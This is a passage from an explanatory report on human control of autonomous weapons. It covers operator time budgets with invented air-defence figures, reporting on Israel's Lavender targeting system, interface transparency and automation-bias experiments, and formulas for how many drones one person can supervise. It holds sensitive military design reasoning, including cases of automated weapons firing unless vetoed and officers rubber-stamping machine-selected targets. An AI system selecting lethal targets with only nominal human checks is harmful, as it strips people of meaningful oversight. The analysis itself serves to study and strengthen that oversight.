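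The project can also change the robot. A camera that reached 185 metres would give the operator 22 seconds even against a runner, and concrete blocks at the gate would stop the vehicle better than the gun could. The most important change, which costs almost nothing, is to have the robot hold fire unless the operator approves. If time ran out, an intruder would then get through, whereas before, the robot would have shot someone nobody had checked. The same number of seconds would guard against a different mistake, so the project has to decide what the robot does when the operator doesn't respond before it argues about X.

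Verifying the delay would then be easy. Validation would have to show whether 22 seconds is long enough for a real operator to recognise the returning patrol, and that result would no longer apply if the army moved the robot from the depot to the edge of a village.

### Miller's four needs

In 2021 Chris Miller, a researcher at the American company SIFT and a member of HFM-330, said that work on meaningful human control needed a definition, a test, a process and metrics. He judged that only the definition was largely in place. (He is not the Miller who would prohibit out-of-the-loop weapons.)

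HFM-330's working description of meaningful human control has given the researchers a stable base for their requirements. Governments have not adopted it as a common definition, and it would need a clause on accountability to satisfy lawyers and philosophers.

HFM-330 has made the most progress on the process. Its system lifecycle starts with law, policy and doctrine, then runs through design, testing, training and mission planning, the mission and a debrief. Designers are supposed to regularly review how work is divided between person and machine, and to treat the loss of human involvement like any other hazard. After missions, people need a way to report that they lost control. If policy or surroundings change, a system may go back for redesign and new tests, possibly in the field.

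Boardman and McNeish identify two ways in which this process is not ready. They expect units to have difficulty reassessing control quickly during an operation, as the robot at the village would require. People can also have control over each system separately but lose it when the systems work together. If the depot robot took its labels from somebody else's drone, its operator might understand the robot perfectly but know nothing about the source of the labels.

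The drafts outline the test, but each project has to supply the pass mark and the trial. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control* (2025), a paper by van Diggelen's team, still describes it as unclear how to turn control into verifiable design requirements. Researchers have suggested candidate approaches, including moral hazard analysis and ethical neglect tolerance, which extends the older question of how long a machine can be left alone to cover ethics.

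Metrics are the least advanced part of this work. HFM-330's methods include measures of situation awareness, which help mainly with the fourth dimension. NATO's summary of HFM-377, the symposium on human control in information warfare for which Boardman and McNeish wrote their paper, called for "robust evaluation metrics" and warned that human factors could become "the first victim of speed (again)". A project could start to fill in "[sufficient time]" by timing operators, but it would have to invent a measure before it could fill in "[sufficient freedom of choice]".

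## How much time does an operator need?

To replace "[sufficient time]" with a number, a project team has to find how long the situation allows the operator and how long a trained operator needs. The team can calculate the first from distances and speeds and measure the second in trials with people.

### The time budget

The clock starts when a sensor picks up a threat. It stops at the last useful moment to act, after which nothing the operator does can change the outcome. Sensing, communication and the weapon itself all use up part of that time. What remains must exceed the time a trained person needs to notice the alert, understand it, decide and act. (If an earlier alert is still waiting for an answer, the wait comes out of the same remainder.)

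In this example, which uses invented numbers, an air-defence site's radar picks up a threat 20 km away, flying straight at the site at 300 metres per second. The defenders must stop it at least 3 km out. Their interceptor flies at 900 metres per second. Classifying the threat and sending the data over the link take 12 seconds.

The threat needs 56.7 seconds to cover the 17 km to the 3 km line. The interceptor needs 3.3 seconds to get there, so it must launch by 53.3 seconds. Subtracting the 12 seconds leaves the person about 41 seconds. The person would have much less time against a faster threat, or one that flies so low that the radar picks it up late.

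| First detected at | Threat speed | Time to the 3 km line | Interceptor flight | Classification and link | Left for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 300 m/s | 56.7 s | 3.3 s | 12 s | 41.3 s |
| 20 km | 900 m/s | 18.9 s | 3.3 s | 12 s | 3.6 s |
| 5 km | 300 m/s | 6.7 s | 3.3 s | 12 s | None (8.7 s short) |

In the last row the interceptor would be too late even if no human were involved.

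The time budget also helps a designer decide which improvements are worth the money. Against the slower threat, each extra kilometre of detection range gives the operator another 3.3 seconds, while an interceptor twice as fast adds only 1.7. If the commander wants the chance to fire a second interceptor after a miss, the first has to meet the threat further out. With 5 seconds allowed to see whether the first shot hit, the operator's time falls from 41 seconds to 30.

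### Why the average operator is the wrong one

Operators can meet a time budget on average and still often exceed it, because the times people take over a task usually have a long tail. Suppose trials show that trained operators take 31 seconds on average to reach a correct decision, against a site's budget of 41 seconds. In these invented trials, half the decisions take less than 28 seconds, but nearly one in five exceeds the budget and one in twenty takes more than 57 seconds. A supplier looking only at the average might reasonably call the requirement met.

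A requirement should therefore use a slow percentile, such as the time within which operators complete 95 per cent of their decisions:

> Against a threat closing at up to 300 m/s, the system SHALL show the operator a classified track at least 57 seconds before the last moment when a launch can still stop the threat 3 km out.

The example site does not meet this requirement. Even if classification were instant, the operator would have only 53 seconds, which is still too little. To meet the requirement, the radar would have to detect the threat at about 25 km.

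The choice of percentile sets the level of risk. If each decision has a one in twenty chance of overrunning, a crew that handles twenty separate alerts in a night has a 64 per cent chance of at least one overrun. A project might accept that risk if an overrun means a lost reconnaissance drone, but not if it means a missile strike on a hospital ship.

Testers should time the whole sequence, from alert to action. Adding up the 95th percentiles for noticing, understanding, deciding and acting gives too high a figure, since few people are slow at every step on the same occasion. Adding up the averages gives only an average total, which many operators will exceed. When the alert comes also matters, because volunteers in a trial expect one, unlike a crew in the sixth quiet hour of a shift.

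### What hurry does to a decision

The invented trials counted only correct decisions because a fast decision is no use if it is wrong. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2019), Cummings points out that people cannot reliably take in all the relevant information in a short time. This applies even to drone operators, who are in no physical danger. She describes operators in a "crucible of time pressure", with too much information and lives at stake, as very far from meaningful human control.

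The evidence that people judge badly in a hurry could justify either giving them more time or taking the decision away from them. Cummings notes that the second line of reasoning led to automated defences such as Patriot and Iron Dome. Evidence of poor judgement under time pressure is therefore not enough to determine which remedy a weapon needs.

More time may also make no difference. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, rejects having a program select a target and a person approve it, citing experiments showing that this creates automation bias. He also rejects giving the person only a short time to veto, which he thinks makes the bias worse. If Sharkey is right about approval, an operator given a minute may agree within five seconds and not use the rest of the time.

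A tester can find out whether operators lack time or evidence by varying the deadline. Suppose operators judge the same set of vehicles with 5, 10, 20 and 40 seconds for each, and wrongly approve attacks on 30, 18, 9 and 8 per cent of the civilian ones. Extra time beyond 20 seconds barely reduces errors, so the system should provide at least about 20 seconds. If the error rate had stayed at 30 per cent, the operators would be short of information or trusting the label, and a longer deadline would not help.

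### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known figure for time per decision comes from Gaza. In an investigation for +972 Magazine, Abraham (2024) reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. In the extract published by Longreads (2024), one source described spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person Lavender had marked was male. The source said that human staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". Abraham also reported that the army did not require officers to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence.

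According to Fortune (2024), Lavender reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100 by how many characteristics they shared with known militants, producing a list that at one point had as many as 37,000 people on it. The sources said Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90 per cent accurate. Fortune could not verify the accounts of these sources, whom Abraham did not name.

In a statement to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. It also rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy to kill tens of thousands of people, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024). The two accounts conflict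 over what Lavender is, but both could be accurate about the checks, since the army described what its rules require and Abraham's sources described what officers did.

Later work has not settled whether the 20-second figure is accurate. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary that the British defence think tank published about nine months into the war, concluded that outsiders cannot fully test the reports unless the army opens its systems to them. It nonetheless interpreted the evidence as showing that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers*, published in September 2024, found that four digital tools in use in Gaza, including Lavender, rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. That finding supports doubts about the list but does not show how long anyone spent checking it.

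If the reported figures are right, the analysts' shortage of time differed from the air-defence crew's because no target was approaching them at 300 metres per second. One person would need about 206 hours to review 37,000 names at 20 seconds each. At 20 minutes each, the review would take about 12,300 hours, or roughly ten weeks for thirty analysts. An army might have reasons not to wait ten weeks, but it could have allowed more time per name by adding staff or shortening the list.

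The reported check, confirming that the target was male, would also have been the wrong one however long it took. If an accuracy of 90 per cent held across the list, some 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The check could catch a mistake only when the person was a woman or a girl, not when Lavender had mistaken a man for a militant. The army could have met a requirement of "at least 20 seconds per target" without catching that second kind of mistake.

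### MANTIS and the empty budget

Operators of MANTIS, a German air-defence system with radar-directed guns that shoot down rockets and shells aimed at a base, really are short of time. The annex to NATO's HFM-322 workshop includes a rapid-defence scenario based on the system.

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a radar detects a rocket 3 km away, approaching at 300 metres per second, and the guns must destroy it at least 1 km out. The rocket covers those 2 km in 6.7 seconds. If the system needs 4 seconds to track it and aim, and the shells take 1 second to arrive, the operator has 1.7 seconds to act. Someone with a hand already on the switch might press it in time, but could not check whether the radar was right.

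Adding an approval step would then lead to deaths on the base and add almost no human judgment. The National Interest's *Autonomous Weapons Are Coming, This is How We Get Them Right* argues on military grounds that even an operator who simply accepts the machine's recommendation slows the response, and that the US Navy built autonomous modes into its Aegis air-defence system and its close-in guns for that reason. When there is no time for approval, people can still decide when to switch the system on and limit what it may shoot at.

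Canellas and Haga mention an even faster system, a German vehicle defence that launches fragmentation grenades at incoming missiles and reacts in less than 400 milliseconds.

### Would a time rule outlaw accepted weapons?

In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control listed minimum standards for meaningful human control, including "sufficient time for deliberation" on the nature of the target, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and the likely accidental effects. Horowitz and Scharre criticized other items on the list in 2015, objecting that people have never had full awareness of a target area and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. They also counted at least 30 countries with supervised autonomous systems that defend ships, vehicles or bases against attacks too fast for people to respond to, and said these systems had been in service for decades without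 raising significant questions about their legality.

In 2016 Canellas and Haga wrote that the time rule, together with the committee's demand for a means of rapidly suspending attacks, would outlaw numerous weapons that armed forces already use without controversy. They also thought "sufficient" was too vague to build or certify to, as was "adequate" information.

The calculation supports the first complaint. An operator who has 1.7 seconds to act cannot deliberate before every shot, and a state that needs the gun will refuse a rule that requires it. The second complaint is weaker now that a project can replace "sufficient" with a percentile and a measured time. The phrase "without controversy" also needs some care, because Horowitz and Scharre themselves cite the Patriot system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and killed the pilots.

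People who favour strict limits have mostly made room for automatic defensive weapons. Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* suggests it might be reasonable to exempt existing automatic defences from a ban if their sole purpose is to protect human life by targeting only incoming munitions. Amoroso and Tamburrini would let operators just supervise attacks and veto them, but only in purely anti-materiel defence. They expect this exception to soften resistance from governments that own Phalanx, Iron Dome or MANTIS. Everywhere else, their default would tie the pace of attacks to human reaction times, which they think would also reduce the risk of machines escalating a conflict before anyone can intervene. They point out that the 2012 American directive already drew a similar line. It allowed supervised autonomy against "time-critical or saturation attacks" on occupied bases and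 vessels, but not for selecting people as targets. Senior officials could waive the policy.

These replies meet the objection, but the veto is less of a safeguard than it sounds. Nobody can veto a particular grenade in 400 milliseconds, so the supervisor of such a system can only switch it off before the attack or after a mistake. An exception that relies on the veto should therefore specify whether the veto applies to each shot or to the whole operation. Otherwise, any accident will be reported as having happened under human supervision, even though the operator's control was only nominal.

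To count as "exclusively targeting incoming munitions", a weapon must be meant only for munitions and have sensors that can tell them from other objects. Few things that carry people fly like a mortar shell, but a missile at 300 metres per second is harder to tell from an airliner, which cruises at about 250. If a weapon could confuse the two, the 41 seconds in the first example are worth protecting, even though the weapon is purely defensive.

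The article from the Arms Control Association singles out systems that automatically fire back at the source of incoming munitions as already raising questions. The time budget helps to distinguish this return fire from intercepting the munitions themselves. A shell in flight lands within seconds. The mortar that fired it may move or fire again, so waiting carries a risk, but an operator can take a minute to check whether the mortar is in a schoolyard without letting the first shell through.

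## What must the interface show?

An operator with a minute to check whether a mortar is in a schoolyard also needs a screen that shows the schoolyard. NATO's drafts call for a "sufficiently accurate" understanding of the situation and the system, and a project team has to turn that phrase into specific displays and controls.

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, blames a poorly designed weapons-control interface. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for UNIDIR, writes that the display gave the crew the false impression that the airliner was descending towards the ship, and that the crew trusted the ship's Aegis system too much. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*,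 argue that the crew trusted Aegis too little, because they rejected its correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. Whoever is right about trust, the crew needed to see at a glance whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so a requirement to display altitude would not have been enough.

### From information to displays and controls

According to Puscas, an interface for an autonomous weapon should let operators monitor the system's status (observability), understand how it behaves (predictability) and influence it (directability). The invented example of the armed robot at the fuel depot, from the discussion of NATO's drafts, shows what that could mean in practice.

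| The operator needs to know | The screen shows | The operator can |
|---|---|---|
| What is it doing? | Its mode, its camera's direction and anything it has labelled hostile | Point the camera elsewhere |
| Why? | The features behind the label, such as a long object, beside live video | Correct the label |
| How sure is it? | How often labels like this one were right in trials | Call up another sensor |
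| What will it do next? | A countdown to the moment it can fire | Hold the countdown |
| Where has nobody tested it? | A warning when fog, heat or location falls outside the trial conditions | Restrict it to watching |
| Has the stop command worked? | The robot's own confirmation that it has stopped | Stop it at any time with one action |

The right-hand column matters because information is of little use to someone who cannot act on it. Puscas describes studies in which drone operators on reconnaissance missions wanted to "fly the camera". They cared about where it pointed, not about the aircraft's roll and pitch, so designers built the controls around the camera. The last row needs two signals because a button that lights up when pressed shows only that the button works. The screen should report "stopped" only after the robot's reply arrives over the radio link.

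Under the American directive on autonomous weapons, trained operators should be able to readily understand the interface. Puscas warns that people may read this as a call for simplicity. Many specialists in cognitive systems engineering think a simple screen hides a weapon's complexity without reducing it.

### Sharkey's five levels

How much an operator needs to see depends partly on how much the machine has already decided. Sharkey's guidelines adapt a scale from research on supervising machinery.

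| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person who knows the target area deliberates and starts the attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates about each one |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person approves it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has a short time to veto it | Unacceptable |
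| 5 | A program selects and attacks | Unacceptable |

Sharkey bases these judgments on the difference between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. When people think fast, they settle on one reading of an ambiguous scene, and so may mistake muckrakes being loaded onto a truck for rifles. They also ignore whatever is missing from view. Someone who sees a man firing a rifle may take him for a fighter, when a look around would show a wolf going after his goats. A designer can help prevent the second mistake by giving the operator a wide view as well as a close-up.

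Sharkey worries about ranked lists even at level 2, because people tend to choose the top item. His main experimental evidence against level 3 is Cummings's study of Tomahawk missiles.

### The Tomahawk experiment

The US Navy was planning a Tomahawk cruise missile that a controller could redirect in flight, with up to 128 missiles in a single strike. Nobody had done this job before, so Cummings and Guerlain had to work out, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, how much a computer should help the controller pick a missile when a new target appeared.

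Seventy engineering students at the University of Virginia trained for about an hour and a half and took a quiz, which six failed. The other 64 each worked through two scenarios on paper. A printed grid listed the missiles down the side and the targets across the top, with the new target's column in red. Numbers in that column showed which missiles could reach the target and how long the controller had left to redirect each one. The students heard a briefing and circled a missile while a classmate timed them with a stopwatch.

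In one scenario, the grid showed only numbers. In the other, it also had a circle beside each of the three candidate missiles, shaded from white for a poor fit to black for the best, as if a computer had ranked them. For half the students, the scenario with circles included intelligence that the computer's formula could not take into account and that made the computer's first choice wrong.

Students decided faster with the circles, and the effect was large (p < 0.001). The circles did not significantly change their accuracy (p = 0.222). But among students who saw the circles, those given a wrong recommendation made more mistakes than those given a right one (p = 0.024). Wrong recommendations didn't slow them down, which suggests that few stopped to consider the conflict between the ranking and the intelligence.

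This is modest evidence. The students were not missile controllers, and each made one decision with the circles. Those with a wrong recommendation also had an extra fact to consider, so their problem may have been harder. Cummings and Guerlain say that the test does not establish cause and effect. They also cite an experiment on in-flight icing, in which pilots with a computer's advice did better than unaided pilots when the advice was right and worse when it was wrong.

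The design for the next prototype let the computer rule out missiles that could not do the job, a tedious search that follows fixed rules. The controller would choose among the rest without a ranking, at least until tests with a better simulator showed how people made the decision.

Sharkey cites the Tomahawk work against level 3, but the students chose from a ranked set of three, which is closer to his level 2. The result supports his worry about ranked lists more directly than his objection to approval. The students were also choosing which missile to send rather than whom to attack.

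### Showing the machine's reasons

Instead of removing the recommendation, the interface can explain it. Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed a three-level model of *transparency*, meaning how well a display lets people understand an automated system. At level 1 the display shows the system's goals and what it proposes to do. Level 2 adds the system's reasoning, and level 3 adds the outcomes it predicts and how uncertain they are. The levels roughly match the three parts of situation awareness: noticing, understanding and foreseeing.

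Chen also worked on an early test of the model, *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Participants directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle, and for each mission a software agent offered a first-choice plan and a backup. The first choice was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Participants performed better and trusted the agent more at higher levels of transparency, with no increase in workload or response time.

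In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students a similar job with 200 missions each. They chose between two vehicles based on travel time, fuel and how easily others could spot them, allowing for conditions such as rain or traffic on the route. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. With low transparency, it showed how much weight it gave to each factor. With high transparency, it also showed its calculations and their projected effect. About half the students also saw each recommendation labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and learned that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent accuracy.

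| | Low transparency | High transparency | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 86% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% | 74% | 64% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Transparency made the students faster and more accurate overall and reduced the workload they felt. For a weapon, the two kinds of error in the first two rows matter most. Over 100 missions with 25 wrong recommendations, the students rejected about 11 good plans with low transparency and about 7 with high, but accepted about 7 bad plans either way. The extra display therefore reduced the error that may let a target escape, but did almost nothing about the one that may kill the people in the minibus.

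The students could have caught the aid's error, because when it missed rain on a vehicle's route, the map showed the rain and the aid's chart did not. They had up to 25 seconds to compare the two and used less than half of that on their correct decisions.

*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people examine information more closely when the machine gives them no recommendation. The 142 students did 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. They chose correctly in 89 per cent of missions with recommendations and 85 per cent without, while the recommendations themselves were right in 82.5 per cent. Cummings and Guerlain dropped recommendations altogether, and this result counts against that choice. Students were slightly better at noticing errors in the displayed information when they had no recommendations (94 per cent against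 93).

The same experiment varied how much extra information students saw. Those who saw the machine's final scores took 19.9 seconds to make a correct decision, compared with 14.2 seconds for those who saw no extra information. Students who also saw how the machine calculated the scores took 15.7 seconds and rated their workload lower than those who saw only the scores. More information can evidently be quicker to use if it saves people from working out a calculation themselves. The extra information clearly improved choices only when it came with a recommendation, though the overall analysis did not confirm that the recommendation made the difference.

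Professionals have also benefited from transparency. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 ship navigators with an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. According to the dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency improved the navigators' awareness and performance without affecting their workload. However, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that some studies found no benefit, or found that people used advice less accurately because they tended to agree with the machine.

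### Confidence, testing and explanations

The confidence labels in Tatasciore's experiment made no overall difference to accuracy. Students agreed with the aid more often and more quickly when it was "highly confident", which was sensible because the labels were accurate. But they rejected only 64 per cent of the wrong recommendations labelled highly confident, so these rare errors were the most likely to get through. A weapon's software may be confidently wrong about objects unlike any in its training data, and in those cases its confidence labels may not be accurate.

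Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier study in which pilots saw a display of the system's changing confidence. The display made them less prone to automation bias, but many adopted a rule of always disagreeing with the system when its confidence was low, even though its advice was sometimes right.

The most direct recent evidence on military users comes from the US Military Academy at West Point. In May 2025, 236 cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge whether each pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They answered, saw advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022. The researchers measured reliance on the AI only in the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information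 to check the advice.

Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials, against 9.0 per cent for the public. Both percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the paper estimates that cadets switched to it in 8.3 per cent of trials and the public in 18.2 per cent, so the cadets still switched about half as often. But the cadets had volunteered for an online survey, and the paper cannot show that their training caused the difference.

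Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, about as often as the public. This figure is hard to interpret because it seems to count everyone who kept their first answer, including cadets who had been right from the start.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing", and in 4.6 per cent when they read that it was "still undergoing testing". The public barely distinguished between the two descriptions. Officers may therefore act on a warning that nobody has tested a weapon in the present conditions. But the experiment assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate. Cadets could not know this, and a supplier's label could mislead an operator in the same way.

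Explanations can also fail outside the laboratory tasks with vehicles. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions with an AI's help. They agreed with it 58.9 per cent of the time without explanations and 56.6 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a research review, found that explanations, particularly several kinds at once, sometimes raised people's mental load or slowed them down. Marking possible targets on the screen does not always help either. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* found that the marks did not improve performance in an undersea detection task at times of day when people were alert.

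Armed forces are now trying AI on tasks much like the Tomahawk one. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes US Air Force exercises in matching aircraft and weapons to targets. Officials were enthusiastic, but the AI proposed some bad or nonsensical options. Nonsensical options are easy to catch, but operators may stop checking advice that is fluent and plausible. Defense One (2026) reports research at Wharton in which people who used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, spent less and less time checking the results and relied even on results they knew were wrong.

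Most of these experiments used students or online volunteers, who may have cared less than an officer would. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, where experts did realistic versions of their own work. But CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes from a case study that interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

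### Evidence the machine did not produce

All three levels in Chen's model describe the machine: its intentions, reasoning, and predictions. A display could satisfy all three and still contain only the machine's account of itself. A much better screen could highlight the hot engine and boxy outline that led to Operator B's label, "enemy vehicle, 95%", but he would still have only that account. The school minibus really does have both features, so the explanation would make the mistake more convincing.

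He lacks *independent evidence*, information that could contradict the label because it does not depend on the same sensor and software. Operator A has it in her view from another aircraft. The Tomahawk students had it in the intelligence briefing, and Tatasciore's students had it on the map. Those experiments show that independent evidence may not be enough, since people can have it in front of them and miss the conflict, but without it they have no conflict to notice.

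Sources of information on the screen can also be less independent than they look. A second camera helps little if both cameras feed the same recognition software and the operator sees only its labels, or if smoke blocks both views. Designers should therefore trace each item on the screen back to its sensor and check whether a fault that produces a wrong label would also corrupt the information meant to reveal the error.

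Puscas considers dashboards that reveal part of an AI's reasoning important, but warns that they add complexities that can compromise human control. If the screen has room for only one more item, a second view of the target will usually help the operator more than such a dashboard.

### A warning that control has gone

NATO's HFM-322 workshop also suggested a display that warns when people have lost control. Operators might not notice this themselves because, as Puscas's review explains, the more reliable a system is, the less likely the people watching it are to be ready when it fails.

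For the depot robot, software could raise the warning when the radio link slows or drops, the robot changes mode without an order, conditions fall outside those of the trials, or the countdown leaves less time than trained operators need. For Operator B, it could also count unanswered alerts. His alerts average one every nine seconds, and he has eight seconds for each. If they arrive at random, about 59 per cent come before his time for the previous one is up, and the warning would be on for much of his shift. He could not fix that himself, but his commander could assign him fewer drones.

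The warning also needs to trigger an action, such as making the weapon hold fire until someone restores control. Otherwise it is one more alert for a person who may already have too many. It can cover only what software can measure. If an operator has plenty of time and a perfect link but is convinced that a minibus is a tank, the display will show no problem.

### Turning a finding into a requirement

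The Tomahawk result, that people chose worse when the recommendation was wrong, can become a requirement with one number to fill in:

> When a recommendation is wrong and other evidence on the display shows this, trained operators' error rate SHALL be at most [2] percentage points higher than that of operators who see the same display without the recommendation.

A tester can run the same recorded cases with the recommendation shown to one group and hidden from another. This separates the effect of the recommendation from the difficulty of the case, which the Tomahawk experiment could not do. An interface so poor that both groups fail would still pass this comparison, so the project also has to cap the total number of wrong choices. Operators could also pass by rejecting every recommendation, so the project has to set a minimum for how often operators accept good advice.

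Errors in the test should also be as rare as they will be in service. The aids in the three vehicle experiments were wrong in 17.5, 25 and 37.5 per cent of missions, which keeps people suspicious. If the real system errs once in 100 recommendations, a trial with 60 errors needs 6,000 decisions. At 20 seconds each, that takes about 33 hours per group, or 1 hour 40 minutes for each operator in a group of twenty.

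If the operators fail, the project could hide the recommendation until they have recorded their own answer, as the West Point survey did, and then rerun the trial.

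## How many drones can one person supervise?

An operator who judges one vehicle well may still do badly with twenty drones, because every drone takes time from the others. Roboticists have a simple formula for how many machines one person can manage, which gives a fair first estimate for steering drones, but deciding what they attack needs a different calculation.

### The fan-out formula

A drone's *neglect time* is how long it can go without attention, on average, before its performance falls below an agreed minimum. It measures the drone's neglect tolerance. *Interaction time* is how long a person takes to bring the performance back up. Suppose a drone can search for 240 seconds before it needs a new area, and the operator takes 30 seconds to assign one. Each drone then needs the operator for 30 seconds of every 270-second cycle, so nine such drones take up all of the operator's time.

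Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the general form. FO is *fan-out*, the number of machines one person can supervise at once, NT is neglect time and IT is interaction time:

> FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

The extra 1 is the drone that the operator is dealing with while the others look after themselves.

The operator could supervise nine drones at most, and only if the drones needed help exactly in turn and the operator never paused. Cummings and Mitchell report that people perform significantly worse once they are busy more than 70 per cent of the time, citing several studies, including Cummings and Guerlain's *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). Each drone in the example takes up 11 per cent of the operator's time, so the operator can supervise up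 to six drones without exceeding that limit.

The answer also depends on what counts as performance. A drone might hold its course for an hour without help, while the operator's picture of the street below goes out of date in a minute. With 30 seconds per interaction, a neglect time of an hour gives a fan-out of 121, and a neglect time of a minute gives 3. A supplier who quotes a fan-out should therefore have to state which measure of performance it is based on.

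### Drones that wait

The formula assumes that a drone gets help as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell describe three reasons why it may have to wait. The operator needs time to think and issue a command. Another drone may be ahead in the queue. Or the operator may not have noticed the problem, which they call a loss of situation awareness. They count the first delay as part of interaction time and add the other two as a waiting time, WT:

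> FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

In the example, 30 seconds of waiting cuts the limit from 9 drones to 5.

The correction is rough because it treats every second of waiting as a second of the operator's time. This is reasonable when the operator has not noticed a problem and is doing nothing. But when a drone waits in a queue because the operator is busy with another, the formula counts those seconds twice, because they are already in the interaction time. The wait also depends on the number of drones, which the formula is meant to calculate, so a team cannot measure the wait with four drones and rely on it for nine. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result only as an upper limit.

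They tested it with 12 people, nine of them military officers or officer trainees, who each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. The drones flew their own routes, and the participants dealt with changes of plan. There were four levels of automation, with three people at each:

- The first level showed the schedule as a table.
- The second showed it as a coloured timeline.
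- The third added warnings of busy periods and suggestions for spreading the work.
- At the fourth, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

On average, drones waited 81.5 seconds while somebody worked on their problem, 35.0 seconds in the queue and 263.7 seconds because nobody had noticed that they needed help. The simulation ran several times faster than a real mission, so the seconds do not carry over, but more than two thirds of the total wait came from people not noticing. Including the waits cut the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by between 36 and 67 per cent. People at the third level struggled in the busier session because they kept trying to perfect the schedule, as the computer suggested, and overlooked drones that needed them. Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge that these results are imprecise, since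 there were only three people per level.

The smallest drop, 36 per cent, came at the fourth level, where the computer fired by default. At the other levels, a lapse of attention could leave a drone circling with its weapon unfired. At the fourth, it would let the drone fire at something nobody had checked. The formula penalises only the first outcome, so it favours the design with less human control.

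### What the studies found

Experiments have not produced a single number. In the simulations that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, one person could control from one to twelve aircraft, depending on how autonomous the aircraft were. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a study by Olsen and Wood in which people sent simulated robots to search an area, and the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. In the paper's own experiments, some tasks showed no such plateau.

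Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, say it is impractical to define one manageable swarm size because the limit varies with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour, so they studied the effect of changing the number of drones. In two online studies, 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones crossing a map. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour and rate the workload from 1 to 7.

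After the swarm shrank by two drones, people tended to rate their workload as high as, or higher than, when the swarm had been the smaller size all along. After it grew by two, they tended to rate their workload the same as, or lower than, when the swarm had been the larger size all along. Changes of eight or more drones eliminated this difference but affected accuracy, which fell after an increase and improved after a decrease. The effects were modest, and software could do the job of spotting a missing drone. Still, taking two drones away from an overloaded operator may not bring immediate relief. In *From One to Many* (2024), people found a task harder as the number of active robots rose, particularly in longer sessions.

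In the doctoral thesis *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) considers the older fan-out models too optimistic. These models use variables that mix up what the robot can do with how the person behaves, and they assume the person deals with one robot at a time.

The formula is still useful for deciding what to test. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of inspection drones, used preliminary trials to time each kind of interaction. Taking manual control took about 38 seconds, including 5 for the pilot to understand the situation, and each drone needed the pilot about once every 263 seconds. The researchers used figures like these to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for the main experiment. A weapons project could choose fleet sizes in the same way, but it would still need to test them in an experiment.

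### Attack decisions as a queue

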